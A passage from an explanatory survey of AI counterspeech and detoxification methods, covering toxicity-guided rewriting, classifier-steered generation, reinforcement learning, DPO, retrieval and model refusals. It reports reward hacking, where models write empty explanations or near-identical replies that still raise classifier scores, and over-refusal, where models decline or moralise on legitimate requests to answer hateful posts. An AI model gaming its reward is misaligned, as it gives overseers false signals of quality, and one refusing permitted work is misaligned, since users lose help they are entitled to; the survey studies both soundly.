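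That share matters because about 85% of the training posts were already in the low-toxicity group. A model without labels that imitates the subreddit will mostly avoid the words Detoxify flags, so the label can do little to improve an ordinary reply. A fair test would take only toxic replies, rewrite each under both settings, and ask raters to compare the results.

Even then, the label might do little to make replies more constructive. Detoxify's scores are very sensitive to rude words, while the raters judged whether a text would help a discussion. Removing "f***ing" from a sentence changes the score a lot, but it may not make an opponent any more willing to answer politely.

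#### How firm are the differences?

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Researchers who classify texts commonly discard data below 0.667, and all four scales are well below that. The ratings are therefore unreliable for any single output, but an average over many outputs is more reliable because much of the individual disagreement cancels out.

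Bose and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of spread, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that each system had n = 100 rated outputs and that individual ratings had a standard deviation σ of 1.2 points. With two ratings per output and an agreement ρ of 0.44, the standard error of a system's average is about

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2n) = 1.2 × √(1.44 / 200) ≈ 0.10

The 95% margin for a difference between two systems is then about 0.28 points. Adding ChatGPT's text raised constructiveness by 0.78 and relevance by 0.46 compared with PCTS, both clearly outside the margin. Authenticity fell by 0.29, which is borderline, and raters agreed least on that scale. The labels' effect on constructiveness was −0.03, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

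The raters did not score ChatGPT's rephrasing by itself, so it is unclear whether passing it through T5-large made the text more authentic, as intended, or only less fluent. They also did not score the real replies from Reddit users, so the authenticity score of 3.79 might be close to what those replies would get or far below it.

Length could explain part of the pattern. In the incubator example, the PCTS+ChatGPT output is more than four times as long as the low-toxicity PCTS output. Longer replies have more room to address the parent post, and they may look less like a typical comment. If such differences in length were common among the 300 outputs, some of the apparent effect of calmer wording came from length.

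### Why a summary can lose the stance

A summary gives the model a reply's topic and often its main claim, but leaves out much of the reply's stance. Suppose a reply says, "You're right that the clinic rules are a mess, but closing the clinics would be worse." A short summary might be "The rules for clinics cause problems." This keeps the topic but drops both the opposition to closing the clinics and the partial agreement with the other person, so a rewrite could follow the summary faithfully and still argue for closure.

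The model fills such gaps from its training data. Most of its r/prochoice data presumably came from people who support abortion rights, so it would tend to complete a vague summary with their views. A visitor who disagreed with the forum might get back a polite version of the opinion they had argued against. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that summaries are not enough to preserve deeper meaning. They propose stating the author's stance explicitly in the prompt, but did not test this.

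They also point out that some opinions cause uncivil arguments in a community even when stated without profanity or personal attacks. Changing the wording won't fully solve that problem if the rewrite has to keep the opinion.

### Setting the label to high

Bose and colleagues warn that their system can also make text more toxic, since users can set the toxicity label to high, and that someone could use it to misrepresent a community. A few hundred vicious comments in a subreddit's style might convince outsiders that its members are extremists. Training on community data increases this risk because it makes the fakes more convincing, and the model can pick up the community's toxicity as well as its style. Bose and colleagues still judged the likely benefits to be greater than the harms and released the system publicly. The page for a related model, infiniterik's *desc-detoxify-sicon*, showed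 two downloads in a month, so few people seem to have used that model.

Their long-term goal raises a similar concern. They wanted to build an "echo-chamber burster" that would write posts in a subreddit's style but argue for the opposing view. They assumed that members would be more willing to listen to posts in a familiar style, but the experiment did not test this, or how members would react on learning that a machine had written the posts.

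### What later rewriting systems changed

Later researchers mostly replaced the toxicity label with explicit checks on the finished text. *Text Detoxification* rewarded rewrites for both low toxicity and similarity to the original. It also tested a T5 model trained on human-written pairs of toxic and polite sentences. A classifier accepted only 63% of this model's rewrites as non-toxic, compared with 86% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same pairs. But BART, another fairly small model, reached 87%, so T5's size cannot fully explain its lower score.

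Adding the goals together has a flaw of its own, because a very civil text can make up for having lost the point. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, ranks rewrites by

U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F

where T is toxicity, S is how much of the meaning survives and F is fluency. Take a rewrite that changes the subject, with T = 0, S = 0.2 and F = 1. It scores 0.76. A faithful but slightly rude rewrite with T = 0.4, S = 0.9 and F = 0.9 scores only 0.735. AMEND avoids this outcome by first rejecting any rewrite with S below 0.72 or F below 0.70. It also generates one of its candidates with an instruction to keep the speaker's stance, which deals directly with the weakness of summaries. Wang evaluated the system with automatic measures only, including a list of toxic words, so whether people would find the stance intact is still unknown.

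How much of a text to rewrite is a separate choice. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had 31 people compare two rewrites of each of 60 harmful texts. For one, the model edited only the phrases marked as harmful, and for the other it could rewrite the whole sentence. Participants preferred the freer rewrite for 39 texts and the narrow edit for 15, with no clear preference for six. The most common reason for choosing the freer rewrite was that the narrow edit left too much harm, and the most common reason for choosing the narrow edit was to avoid unnecessary changes. The same model wrote all the rewrites, so the results might differ for other models.

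*LLM in the Loop* (2025) concludes that some toxic texts cannot be made non-toxic without changing their meaning, which seems right for a post that is only an insult. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences in 15 languages, warns that people may see excessive detoxification as censorship.

A rewrite can keep a message's topic but hide how its author feels. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked models to polish messages before sending, then tested whether classifiers could still rank the messages by how hostile the originals were. After polishing by Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers kept only 42% of their ability to rank hostility, but 98% of their ability to identify the topic. A mildly dismissive comment and an openly hostile one could become nearly indistinguishable. This may help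 the conversation, but it gives readers less information about the person they are talking to.

Models still struggle to sound like real users. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate replies by real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Giving the models sample replies by the same user and relevant earlier posts made the imitations harder for a classifier to detect. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and sometimes made them easier to detect, so training on a community's posts may not be enough to make a model sound like a member. Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 candidates per reply. The most human-looking candidate was also the closest in meaning to the user's real reply only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

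## Steering the wording, and training on the predicted outcome

A system that writes counterspeech from scratch has no draft to follow, so its guidance affects what the reply is about as well as how it sounds. Some methods use a second model to adjust the probability of each word. Others score whole replies by how the conversation is likely to continue. Either approach can improve a system's scores without improving its replies.

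### Steering each word with a second model

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use the classifier method described earlier, in which the probability of each possible next word is multiplied by the chance that the text will have the wanted property. They add a strength, w, as an exponent:

p_w(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xᵢ)^w

Here a is the property, such as being non-toxic. At w = 0 the classifier has no influence, w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and values above 1 give the classifier more weight than the language model.

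Suppose a model is answering an angry post about immigration, and only three words could come next.

| Next word | Language model | Chance of being non-toxic | Result at w = 1 | Result at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| "immigrants" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| "everyone" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.77 |

At w = 1 the products are 0.05, 0.18 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum, 0.41, gives the results in the table. The insult has become unlikely, and "immigrants" is as likely as "everyone". At w = 4 the insult is practically impossible, but "immigrants" has also fallen to 0.23, below its original probability, so strong steering removes the insult first and then the topic. The word isn't rude, but a toxicity classifier can easily assign it some probability of being toxic, because hostile comments mention immigrants too.

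Krause and colleagues set w to 30. In the example, this would leave "immigrants" with a probability of about 1 in 130,000. The real effect is milder because they average the classifier's evidence over the length of the text, so a single word changes the estimate less as the text grows. But they also discard the words the classifier rates lowest, and with their settings this would remove "immigrants" from the example at any strength.

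GeDi's main advance was speed. An ordinary classifier would have to process the draft once for every possible next word, usually more than 20,000 times. Krause and colleagues instead trained a small language model on texts that each began with a label, such as "toxic" or "non-toxic". At each step, they run this model twice, once with each label, to get two probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. If the draft so far is neutral, a word with a probability of 0.02 in non-toxic text and 0.18 in toxic text has a 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 0.1 chance of being non-toxic, like the insult in the example. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.116 with PPLM, an earlier method.

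The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, by having it continue the openings of toxic comments. Raters scored 100 continuations per version for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3. The average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how the guide had been trained, and the quality of the language did not fall. Nobody rated whether the continuations stayed on topic, so the test can't show whether steering also removed topics.

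At first, the guide sometimes made the model stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the guide could give a high probability of being non-toxic only to a finished text, which favored ending early. They fixed the problem by setting the guide's starting probability that a text was non-toxic to about 0.88.

### CounterGeDi

In *CounterGeDi*, Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied the method to counterspeech. They generated replies with DialoGPT, a 345-million-parameter model trained on Reddit conversations, and trained separate guides for politeness, non-toxicity and four emotions. To steer towards several properties at once, they multiplied the guides' probabilities together, giving each guide its own strength.

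They fine-tuned DialoGPT on three datasets. Two of them pair real hateful posts, 5,257 from Reddit and 14,614 from the social network Gab, with replies by paid crowd workers. The third, CONAN, has 408 hateful texts written for the dataset, with replies by staff of non-governmental organisations. Most posts have several replies, so there are 14,223 pairs for Reddit, 41,580 for Gab and 3,864 for CONAN. With a single guide, they set w to 1 and left the first ten tokens of each reply unguided.

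| Dataset | Non-toxicity score (0–1), without and with its guide | Politeness score (0–7), without and with its guide | Word overlap with a human reply, without and with the non-toxicity guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | 0.64 → 0.68 | 3.91 → 4.54 | 12.7 → 13.8 |
| Reddit | 0.82 → 0.87 | 5.24 → 6.05 | 6.9 → 8.1 |
| Gab | 0.81 → 0.85 | 5.14 → 6.11 | 7.7 → 8.7 |

Saha and colleagues conclude from the last column that guidance did not make the replies less relevant. That column reports BLEU-2, which counts the words and word pairs that a reply shares with one written by a person. It is weak evidence of relevance because a stock phrase that many crowd workers used can match well without addressing the post. GPS, an earlier system that generates a pool of candidate replies and picks one, scored 41.5 on CONAN even though its replies contained little that was new. Saha and colleagues also split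 the pairs at random, so most CONAN posts in the test set probably appeared in the training set with a different reply.

A more basic reason to doubt that the method keeps replies relevant is that each guide receives only the reply written so far, not the hateful post. It therefore has no information about whether a sentence answers that post. DialoGPT does receive the post, but the guide can outweigh DialoGPT. When Saha and colleagues steered towards joy, one reply to a hateful comment about privilege included "we hope you have fun! mwahaha peace out and cool weather".

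Human raters confirmed the gain in politeness. For Gab, for example, the politeness rating rose from 2.17 to 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5, though there were only 20 comparisons per dataset. Saha and colleagues did not ask the raters about toxicity because the automatic scores with and without the guide were so close. No human ratings confirm the improvement of 0.04 or 0.05, and readers might not notice it.

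The toxicity guide was also the least accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds, was 0.60, while the guides for politeness and the emotions all scored above 0.9. Steering towards joy, politeness and non-toxicity together produced higher non-toxicity scores than steering towards non-toxicity alone (0.74 against 0.68 on CONAN), apparently because a toxicity classifier readily rates cheerful text as non-toxic.

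### Steering by the predicted outcome

A reply's politeness doesn't determine whether it starts or ends a fight, so Hong and colleagues tried to steer replies towards a good outcome instead of a particular tone. One of their outcome classifiers uses the post and the reply to predict whether incivility in the conversation will be low, medium or high. The other predicts whether the attacker will return without hate, return with hate, or stay away.

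The training data came from 39 subreddits. According to the first version of the paper, Hong and colleagues had 41,727 pairs of a hateful comment and a reply for the incivility classifier, but only 27,941 for the re-entry classifier because some comments lacked author information.

They then compared four ways of guiding Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model. The test used 2,843 pairs of Reddit posts and crowd-written replies from the same collection that CounterGeDi used.

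- **Prompting.** The instruction asks for a reply that could lead to low incivility in the follow-up conversation, or one that would bring the attacker back for constructive engagement.
- **Best-of-N selection.** Of 5 or 10 drafts, the software keeps the one that the classifier most confidently labels with the wanted outcome. If no draft gets that label, it picks one at random.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on human counterspeech, such as the CONAN replies, or on Reddit replies that preceded the wanted outcome.
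- **Reinforcement learning.** The classifier's verdict on each reply serves as the reward.

Best-of-10 selection was the most effective method by the classifier's count. With a plain request for counterspeech, 23% of the test posts got a reply that the classifier labelled as leading to low incivility. This share was low partly because the model declined to answer some posts. Asking for low incivility raised it to 54%, and choosing the best of 5 or 10 drafts raised it further, to 81% and 86%. Reinforcement learning reached 77%. Fine-tuning on Reddit replies that had preceded low incivility reached only 18%, less than the plain request. The crowd workers' own replies scored 27%, but this is a prediction because nobody posted them.

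### The reward and its penalty

The reinforcement learning maximises

R = r − β × KL

where r is the classifier's verdict, worth 2 points for low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. For the re-entry classifier, a return without hate is worth 2, no return 1, and a return with hate 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model in training differs from the original model. Let π(y | m) be the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after post m, and π₀(y | m) the probability that the original model gives it. KL is the average of log(π / π₀) over the replies that the model in training writes. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the model in training gives more probability to replies that the original would rarely have written. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence, and Hong and colleagues started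 it at 0.1.

Without the penalty, all texts that earn 2 points are equally good, even if they are ungrammatical or the same for every post. Suppose that an ordinary reply earns r = 1 and contributes 2 to KL, while an odd phrase that the classifier happens to rate highly earns r = 2 and contributes 15. With β = 0.1, the totals are 0.8 and 0.5, so the ordinary reply scores higher. With β = 0.05, they are 0.9 and 1.25, so the odd phrase scores higher. If β is very high, training hardly changes the model.

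The mathematics also shows how weak a penalty of 0.1 can be. The model that maximises the average of R is

π*(y | m) = π₀(y | m) × exp(r / β) / Z(m)

where Z(m) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This resembles GeDi's formula, with whole replies in place of words and 1/β in the role of the strength w. At β = 0.1, each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training normally stops long before this limit, but it keeps pushing in that direction.

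Another weakness is that the penalty barely affects phrases that the original model already uses often. Llama 2 Chat readily appeals for respect and dignity, so it can make such appeals more often with little penalty. This probably explains why many replies after reinforcement learning consisted of general claims, such as that it is important to treat everyone with respect.

One model's replies lost almost all their variety. Hong and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the crowd-written replies and then trained it with the incivility classifier as the reward. Afterwards, its replies to the whole test set used only words that also appeared in the crowd workers' replies, and the ratio of different words to total words rounded to zero. It presumably wrote almost the same reply every time. Even so, the share of replies labelled as leading to low incivility rose from 11% to 30%, and an automatic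 measure of text quality rose from 0.77 to 0.80.

### What the classifier and the raters preferred

Two graduate assistants judged 50 replies per method without knowing which method had produced them. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it suited the conversation in style and civility, whether it was relevant to the hateful comment, and whether it seemed likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation.

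| Method | Classifier predicts low incivility | Suitable | Relevant | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, prompt asks for low incivility | 54% | 58% | 78% | 52% |
| Best of 10, same prompt | 86% | 50% | 88% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on CONAN | 23% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

The ratings in the first row appear only in the paper's first version. The published version keeps the other three rows unchanged and labels the best-of-10 ratings "Prompt".

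Best-of-10 selection produced the most relevant replies, but half of them did not suit Reddit. Some were letters, essays with a title and an introduction, or invented conversations between several users. The prompted model could write up to 512 tokens, twice the limit during reinforcement learning, which may partly explain these unsuitable replies. The model fine-tuned on CONAN wrote short replies that looked like ordinary comments, but 32% were irrelevant to the hateful comment, and a few used derogatory language.

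With 50 replies per method, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The data therefore don't show whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is better, but best-of-10 selection was clearly less suitable than fine-tuning and seemed less effective. The classifier ranked best-of-10 selection above fine-tuning. The raters were also only predicting effectiveness, and they agreed just 64% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

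The most useful comparison is between one reply and the best of ten, since both used the same model and prompt and differed only in selection. Selection raised the classifier's figure by 32 points and the raters' assessment of effectiveness by 2. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate real benefit, but the ratings provide no evidence of a gain as large as the classifier's.

### How a score can rise without a better conversation

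The classifiers were weak. Each had an average F1 of 0.46, weighted by how common the outcomes were. The incivility classifier was right on 48% of real Reddit replies, while always answering "medium" would have been right on 49%.

The label that matters most here is "low incivility". It was correct for 32% of the real replies that received it, only slightly more than the roughly 28% of all real replies that preceded low incivility. These figures and the classifier's recall (it found 27% of the low-incivility cases) imply a rate of about 27% among replies without the label, so replies with the label were about 5 percentage points more likely to precede a calm thread. If the same rates held for the model's replies, raising the labelled share from 23% to 86% would make about 3 more threads in every 100 calm.

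Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the classifier is as accurate on a model's text as on Reddit users' replies, and that the features it detects cause calmer threads. But calm replies may just tend to follow milder posts, as the evidence from real threads showed.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts makes the problem worse, because a draft can win through an error in its score as well as through its quality. Suppose that scores and real quality both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but its real quality will average only ρ × 1.54 above the mean, or 0.15 if ρ = 0.1. More drafts will raise the expected score, but with such a weak classifier they hardly improve the reply. If the classifier gives higher scores to a harmful feature, such as an essay format, selection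 can lower quality.

Researchers call this over-optimization, which means optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. One way to detect it is to score the replies with a measure that wasn't used to select them. The re-entry classifier predicted that 55% of the replies chosen by the incivility classifier would bring the attacker back without hate, only a slight improvement on 49% for single replies. The two goals can also conflict. When Hong and colleagues selected for non-hateful re-entry instead, the number of replies predicted to lead to high incivility rose from 629 to 890, perhaps because a reply that brings the attacker back can also prolong the argument.

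Hong and colleagues defend the classifiers by arguing that they only need to rank replies. They cite earlier work in which similar models compared two replies to the same hateful comment and predicted, with an F1 between 0.66 and 0.75, which would lead to the more civil conversation. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) makes a similar argument that, when a training method compares several responses to the same prompt, an imperfect reward can still push the model in a helpful direction if it ranks the responses correctly.

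This argument holds only if the classifier ranks the model's own texts correctly. Ten drafts by one model are probably much more alike than replies by different Reddit users, and so harder to rank. During training, the model also moves towards texts unlike those the classifier learned from. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) gives an example from hateful meme detection. The model was supposed to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, but it learned to write very short or empty explanations that still earned a high reward. A penalty for short explanations reduced the problem, but such fixes only work for faults that researchers have noticed.

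### Training on pairs of replies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the separate reward model. Its training data consist of pairs of replies to the same post, one preferred and one rejected. The formula for π* above can be rearranged to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r = β log(π* / π₀) + β log Z(m)

As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, Z cancels out when two replies to the same post are compared, so nobody has to calculate it. What remains is an ordinary training loss, which *NaturalFlow* (2026), a paper on speech translation, gives in its standard form. In the notation used here, with y₊ for the preferred reply and y₋ for the rejected one, it is

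L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y₊ | m) / π₀(y₊ | m)) − β log(π(y₋ | m) / π₀(y₋ | m)) ) ]

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely, and the rejected reply less likely, than under the starting model. As before, β controls how far the model may move from the starting model.

DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but according to the survey it explores fewer kinds of output, depends heavily on the quality of the preferences, and can exploit length. If the preferred replies tend to be longer, the model may learn to write longer replies without making them better.

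Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, tried DPO on Llama 3. They first fine-tuned the model on hateful texts, replies and background facts, with 396 training examples per language. For DPO, they used the existing replies as the preferred ones and GPT-4o to write the rejected ones. A language model then scored the results.

| Language | Judge's score, fine-tuning only | Judge's score, with DPO | Average length, fine-tuning only | Average length, with DPO |
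|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 1,191 | 30.4 | 43.0 |
| Basque | 1,107.5 | 1,145 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Italian | 830 | 1,004 | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 873 | 35.1 | 43.8 |

DPO clearly raised the scores in English and Italian, made little difference in Basque and slightly lowered the score in Spanish. The replies also became longer in all four languages, so length may account for some of the gain.

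The rejected replies limited what the model could learn. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4o write them, asking for one or two sentences supporting the hate speech. The training therefore taught the model to prefer counterspeech to hatred, which it could already largely do after fine-tuning. The training pairs didn't compare a calm reply with a sarcastic one, or a specific reply with a bland one. No person ranked any replies for this purpose, although the paper describes the method as aligning the model with human preferences.

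Their examples also show a change in tone. In reply to a dehumanising remark about Jews, the fine-tuned models wrote that every religion upholds equal human dignity. The DPO model added a confrontational question about whether the author was unaware of this. Wadhwa and colleagues regard that as more effective, but it could equally provoke another insult. In another example, the background text quoted Muslims who reject ISIS as un-Islamic. The DPO model turned this religious judgement into the false claim that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". Wadhwa and colleagues present this reply as an improvement on the fine-tuned model's, which accurately stated that violence by a small minority does not make all Muslims guilty.

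### Looking up facts before replying

Giving the model evidence is a more direct way to keep a reply on the subject. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, collected 32,792 documents from United Nations and European Union sources and split them into about 3.2 million paragraphs. Their system uses a form of retrieval-augmented generation. For each hateful post, it retrieves the three most similar paragraphs, summarises them, and gives the summaries to a language model as background for writing a reply of at most two sentences.

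Twenty-six people rated replies to ten hateful posts. Four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote two replies to every post, one with retrieval and one without. With retrieval, average factuality across the models rose from 1.91 to 2.33 on a scale from 1 to 3, while relevance hardly changed, from 2.63 to 2.67. Participants considered 69% of the replies with retrieval effective, compared with 53% of those without. Among participants who belonged to at least one of the attacked groups, the share rose from 43% to 68%. The exact percentages might not hold for other posts, since the study used only ten, but factuality and perceived effectiveness improved for all four models.

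Retrieval had some drawbacks. An automatic safety score fell slightly for every model, for example from 0.993 to 0.982 for GPT-4o-mini. Damo and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material in the retrieved paragraphs caused the drop. The score may also have fallen because replies that give evidence about violence or discrimination have to mention them. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the average reply grew from 35 tokens to at least 54. Damo and colleagues also point out that the formal language of official documents may not suit social media.

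Retrieved evidence does not guarantee that a reply is accurate. Damo and colleagues used a language model to compare GPT-4o-mini's replies with the retrieved paragraphs. It detected very few contradictions but rated the most likely relationship as neutral, meaning that the paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted the reply. Some of the unsupported content is harmless opinion or explanation, but it could also include invented facts.

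FIRE, the system in *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026), uses two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, without fine-tuning either. The first copy classifies a hateful post as misinformation, a stereotype, a conspiracy theory, dehumanisation or a non-factual expression of contempt. For the first three categories, it also writes a web search query. The second copy writes the reply using the classification, the search results and similar examples from a collection of annotated posts. When the most similar examples have different category labels, the system gives the first copy examples from the two most likely categories and requires it to justify its choice.

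Nath and colleagues compared FIRE with earlier systems and with larger models they had fine-tuned on the same dataset. The test set had 489 posts.

| System | Toxicity | Semantic similarity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 0.035 | 0.472 | 0.467 |
| CoARL | 0.019 | 0.549 | 0.579 |
| HiPPrO | 0.018 | 0.574 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.018 | 0.558 | 0.623 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.019 | 0.556 | 0.810 |
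| FIRE | 0.016 | 0.574 | 0.969 |
| FIRE without web search | 0.017 | 0.535 | 0.832 |

Nath and colleagues report an 11% reduction in toxicity, from 0.018 to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all the systems already score so close to zero that this measure no longer separates good replies from poor ones.

The gap in factuality is much larger, but the comparison favours FIRE because the score measures whether a reply agrees with evidence stored in the dataset, and the fine-tuned models couldn't look anything up. A fairer comparison is with models that received the most similar annotated example and its evidence, the best of which scored 0.715. The diagnosis also seems to matter, since factuality fell to 0.62 when a single model had the same search tool and examples but no separate analyst.

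Thirty annotators also ranked replies by FIRE and three other systems. They ranked FIRE's replies above the fine-tuned Llama model's in 86% of comparisons for relevance, 89% for adequacy and 93% for strength of argument. These are the largest human-rated gains among the methods covered here, and they came from models less than a quarter the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

In one example, FIRE's reply was more specific than the fine-tuned Llama model's but still partly generic. The post claimed that no Muslims are compatible with any Western society. The fine-tuned Llama model replied that integration varies between countries and that many Muslims contribute positively. FIRE's reply directly refuted the claim about all Muslims by citing Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, as a counterexample, but it then added two sentences about diversity and mutual growth that would fit almost any post about a minority.

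## When models refuse, or answer safely and say little

The systems described so far are useful only if the model writes a reply that deals with the post. Sometimes the model refuses, writes a lecture on tolerance that would fit any hateful post, or replies politely without challenging the hateful premise. A toxicity classifier can't detect these failures because the text isn't rude.

### Why a request to oppose hatred can trigger a refusal

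Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model may then also refuse harmless requests that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

A request for counterspeech looks like a harmful request because it contains real hateful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) therefore call a refusal false if the instruction is acceptable, however toxic the accompanying text. By this standard, a model should respond to "Write a calm answer to this post" even if the post is full of slurs.

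Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation of how models come to confuse the two. Safety training typically minimises a loss of the form

L = α × Σ l(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ l(harmless request, helpful answer)

where l is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and α sets the weight of the refusals. Nothing in the first sum tells the model which part of a harmful request made it harmful. If the request is "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", the model can also learn to associate "Can you help me" and "create a video" with refusing.

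Xue and colleagues removed the harmful intent from the training requests and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them, and with general harmless examples mixed in (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%. Replacing about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones built from the same wording as the harmful requests cut refusals on one set of ordinary questions from 57% to 21%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered on another test rose from 1% to 8%.

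They did not test counterspeech, but if the explanation is right, training on hateful posts paired with good replies should reduce refusals. The explanation is still partial. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing methods give a limited understanding of why correctly trained models reject harmless requests.

Refusal training may also encourage models to lecture. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, includes 5,200 examples in which a model avoids engaging with a harmful request. In some, the model declines directly. In others, it explains the possible negative consequences or moves the conversation to a safer topic. These are reasonable answers to someone who wants help with a crime, but a model that treats a request for counterspeech the same way will explain that hatred is harmful without mentioning the claim in the post.

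### How often models refuse

In Hong and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 7B Chat gave a valid reply to 83% of the 2,843 test posts when simply asked for counterspeech. The share rose to 92% when the request asked for low incivility, and to 94% when it asked for a reply that would bring the attacker back constructively. Perhaps stating the aim made it clearer that the request was harmless. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the share was 100%.

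"Valid" here means only that the reply was not empty, so a written refusal such as "I can't help with that" would count. Even the model that had lost almost all variety in training scored 100%.

With the plain request, choosing from ten drafts raised the share of valid replies only from 83% to 87%. If each draft had an independent 17% chance of being empty, almost every post would have had at least one non-empty draft. Either the model repeatedly refused to answer the same posts, or the classifier that selected the drafts often chose an empty one.

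Somewhat newer models rarely refuse this task outright. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) asked three models to reply to about 7,000 hateful texts. They found no refusals by GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, and at most 0.9% by Cohere's Command R7B, which was sensitive to sexist slurs. A slur sometimes led that model to answer as if it were the victim. They searched for common refusal phrases, so they would have missed empty replies, the only failures that Hong and colleagues counted. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't give a precise measure of the improvement.

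The models' replies were also hard to use. In one dataset, staff of non-governmental organisations wrote an average of 25 words per reply, at about an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level. The models wrote 52 to 72 words with a plain prompt and up to 122 when told to be compassionate, and most of their replies required a college reading level.

Refusal rates look much higher when researchers count moralising. Im and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to detoxify hateful or offensive posts while preserving the meaning, which is a different task from writing counterspeech. They counted a rewrite with added moral advice as a refusal, and the rates ranged from 3% to 32% depending on the model and dataset.

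Other researchers define refusal differently. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) counts an output as a refusal if the model addresses the user instead of producing a post, so a moralising post is not a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts answers that seem helpful but withhold what the user asked for, so it could classify the same post as a refusal.

#### Which posts models refuse

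Im and colleagues found that refused posts were generally more toxic than average, but the group under attack seemed to matter more than swear words. In HateXplain, the dataset with the highest refusal rates, only about 20% of the refused posts contained a swear word. The share of refused posts that targeted nationality was 1.63 times the share of all posts that did. The same ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If posts about nationality are also the most hateful, that would explain some of the difference.

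Models can refuse a prompt just because it names a group, even if it contains no hatred. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model responded to a statement of pride in being Jewish by declining to write anything "discriminatory or offensive". People who want help answering an attack on their own group could easily write a prompt that names it.

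Models that refused harmless requests more often were not generally safer. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests designed to look dangerous, and this rate was almost uncorrelated with how often they complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of the harmless requests and answering 0.16% of the harmful ones unsafely.

#### Newer models and published guidelines

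GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, could still be very cautious. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), it refused about 22% of the samples, including some counterspeech, in a test of detecting hate in combined images and text. But *Echoes of Norms* (2026) used GPT-5 to write the counterspeech for its study of bots, so the model's refusals when detecting hate are a poor guide to whether it will write counterspeech.

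Anthropic reports that its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have "very low rates of over-refusal" on topics covered by its usage policy. It also describes the rate for its Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. Both statements are about harmless requests in general, and counterspeech is probably a harder case.

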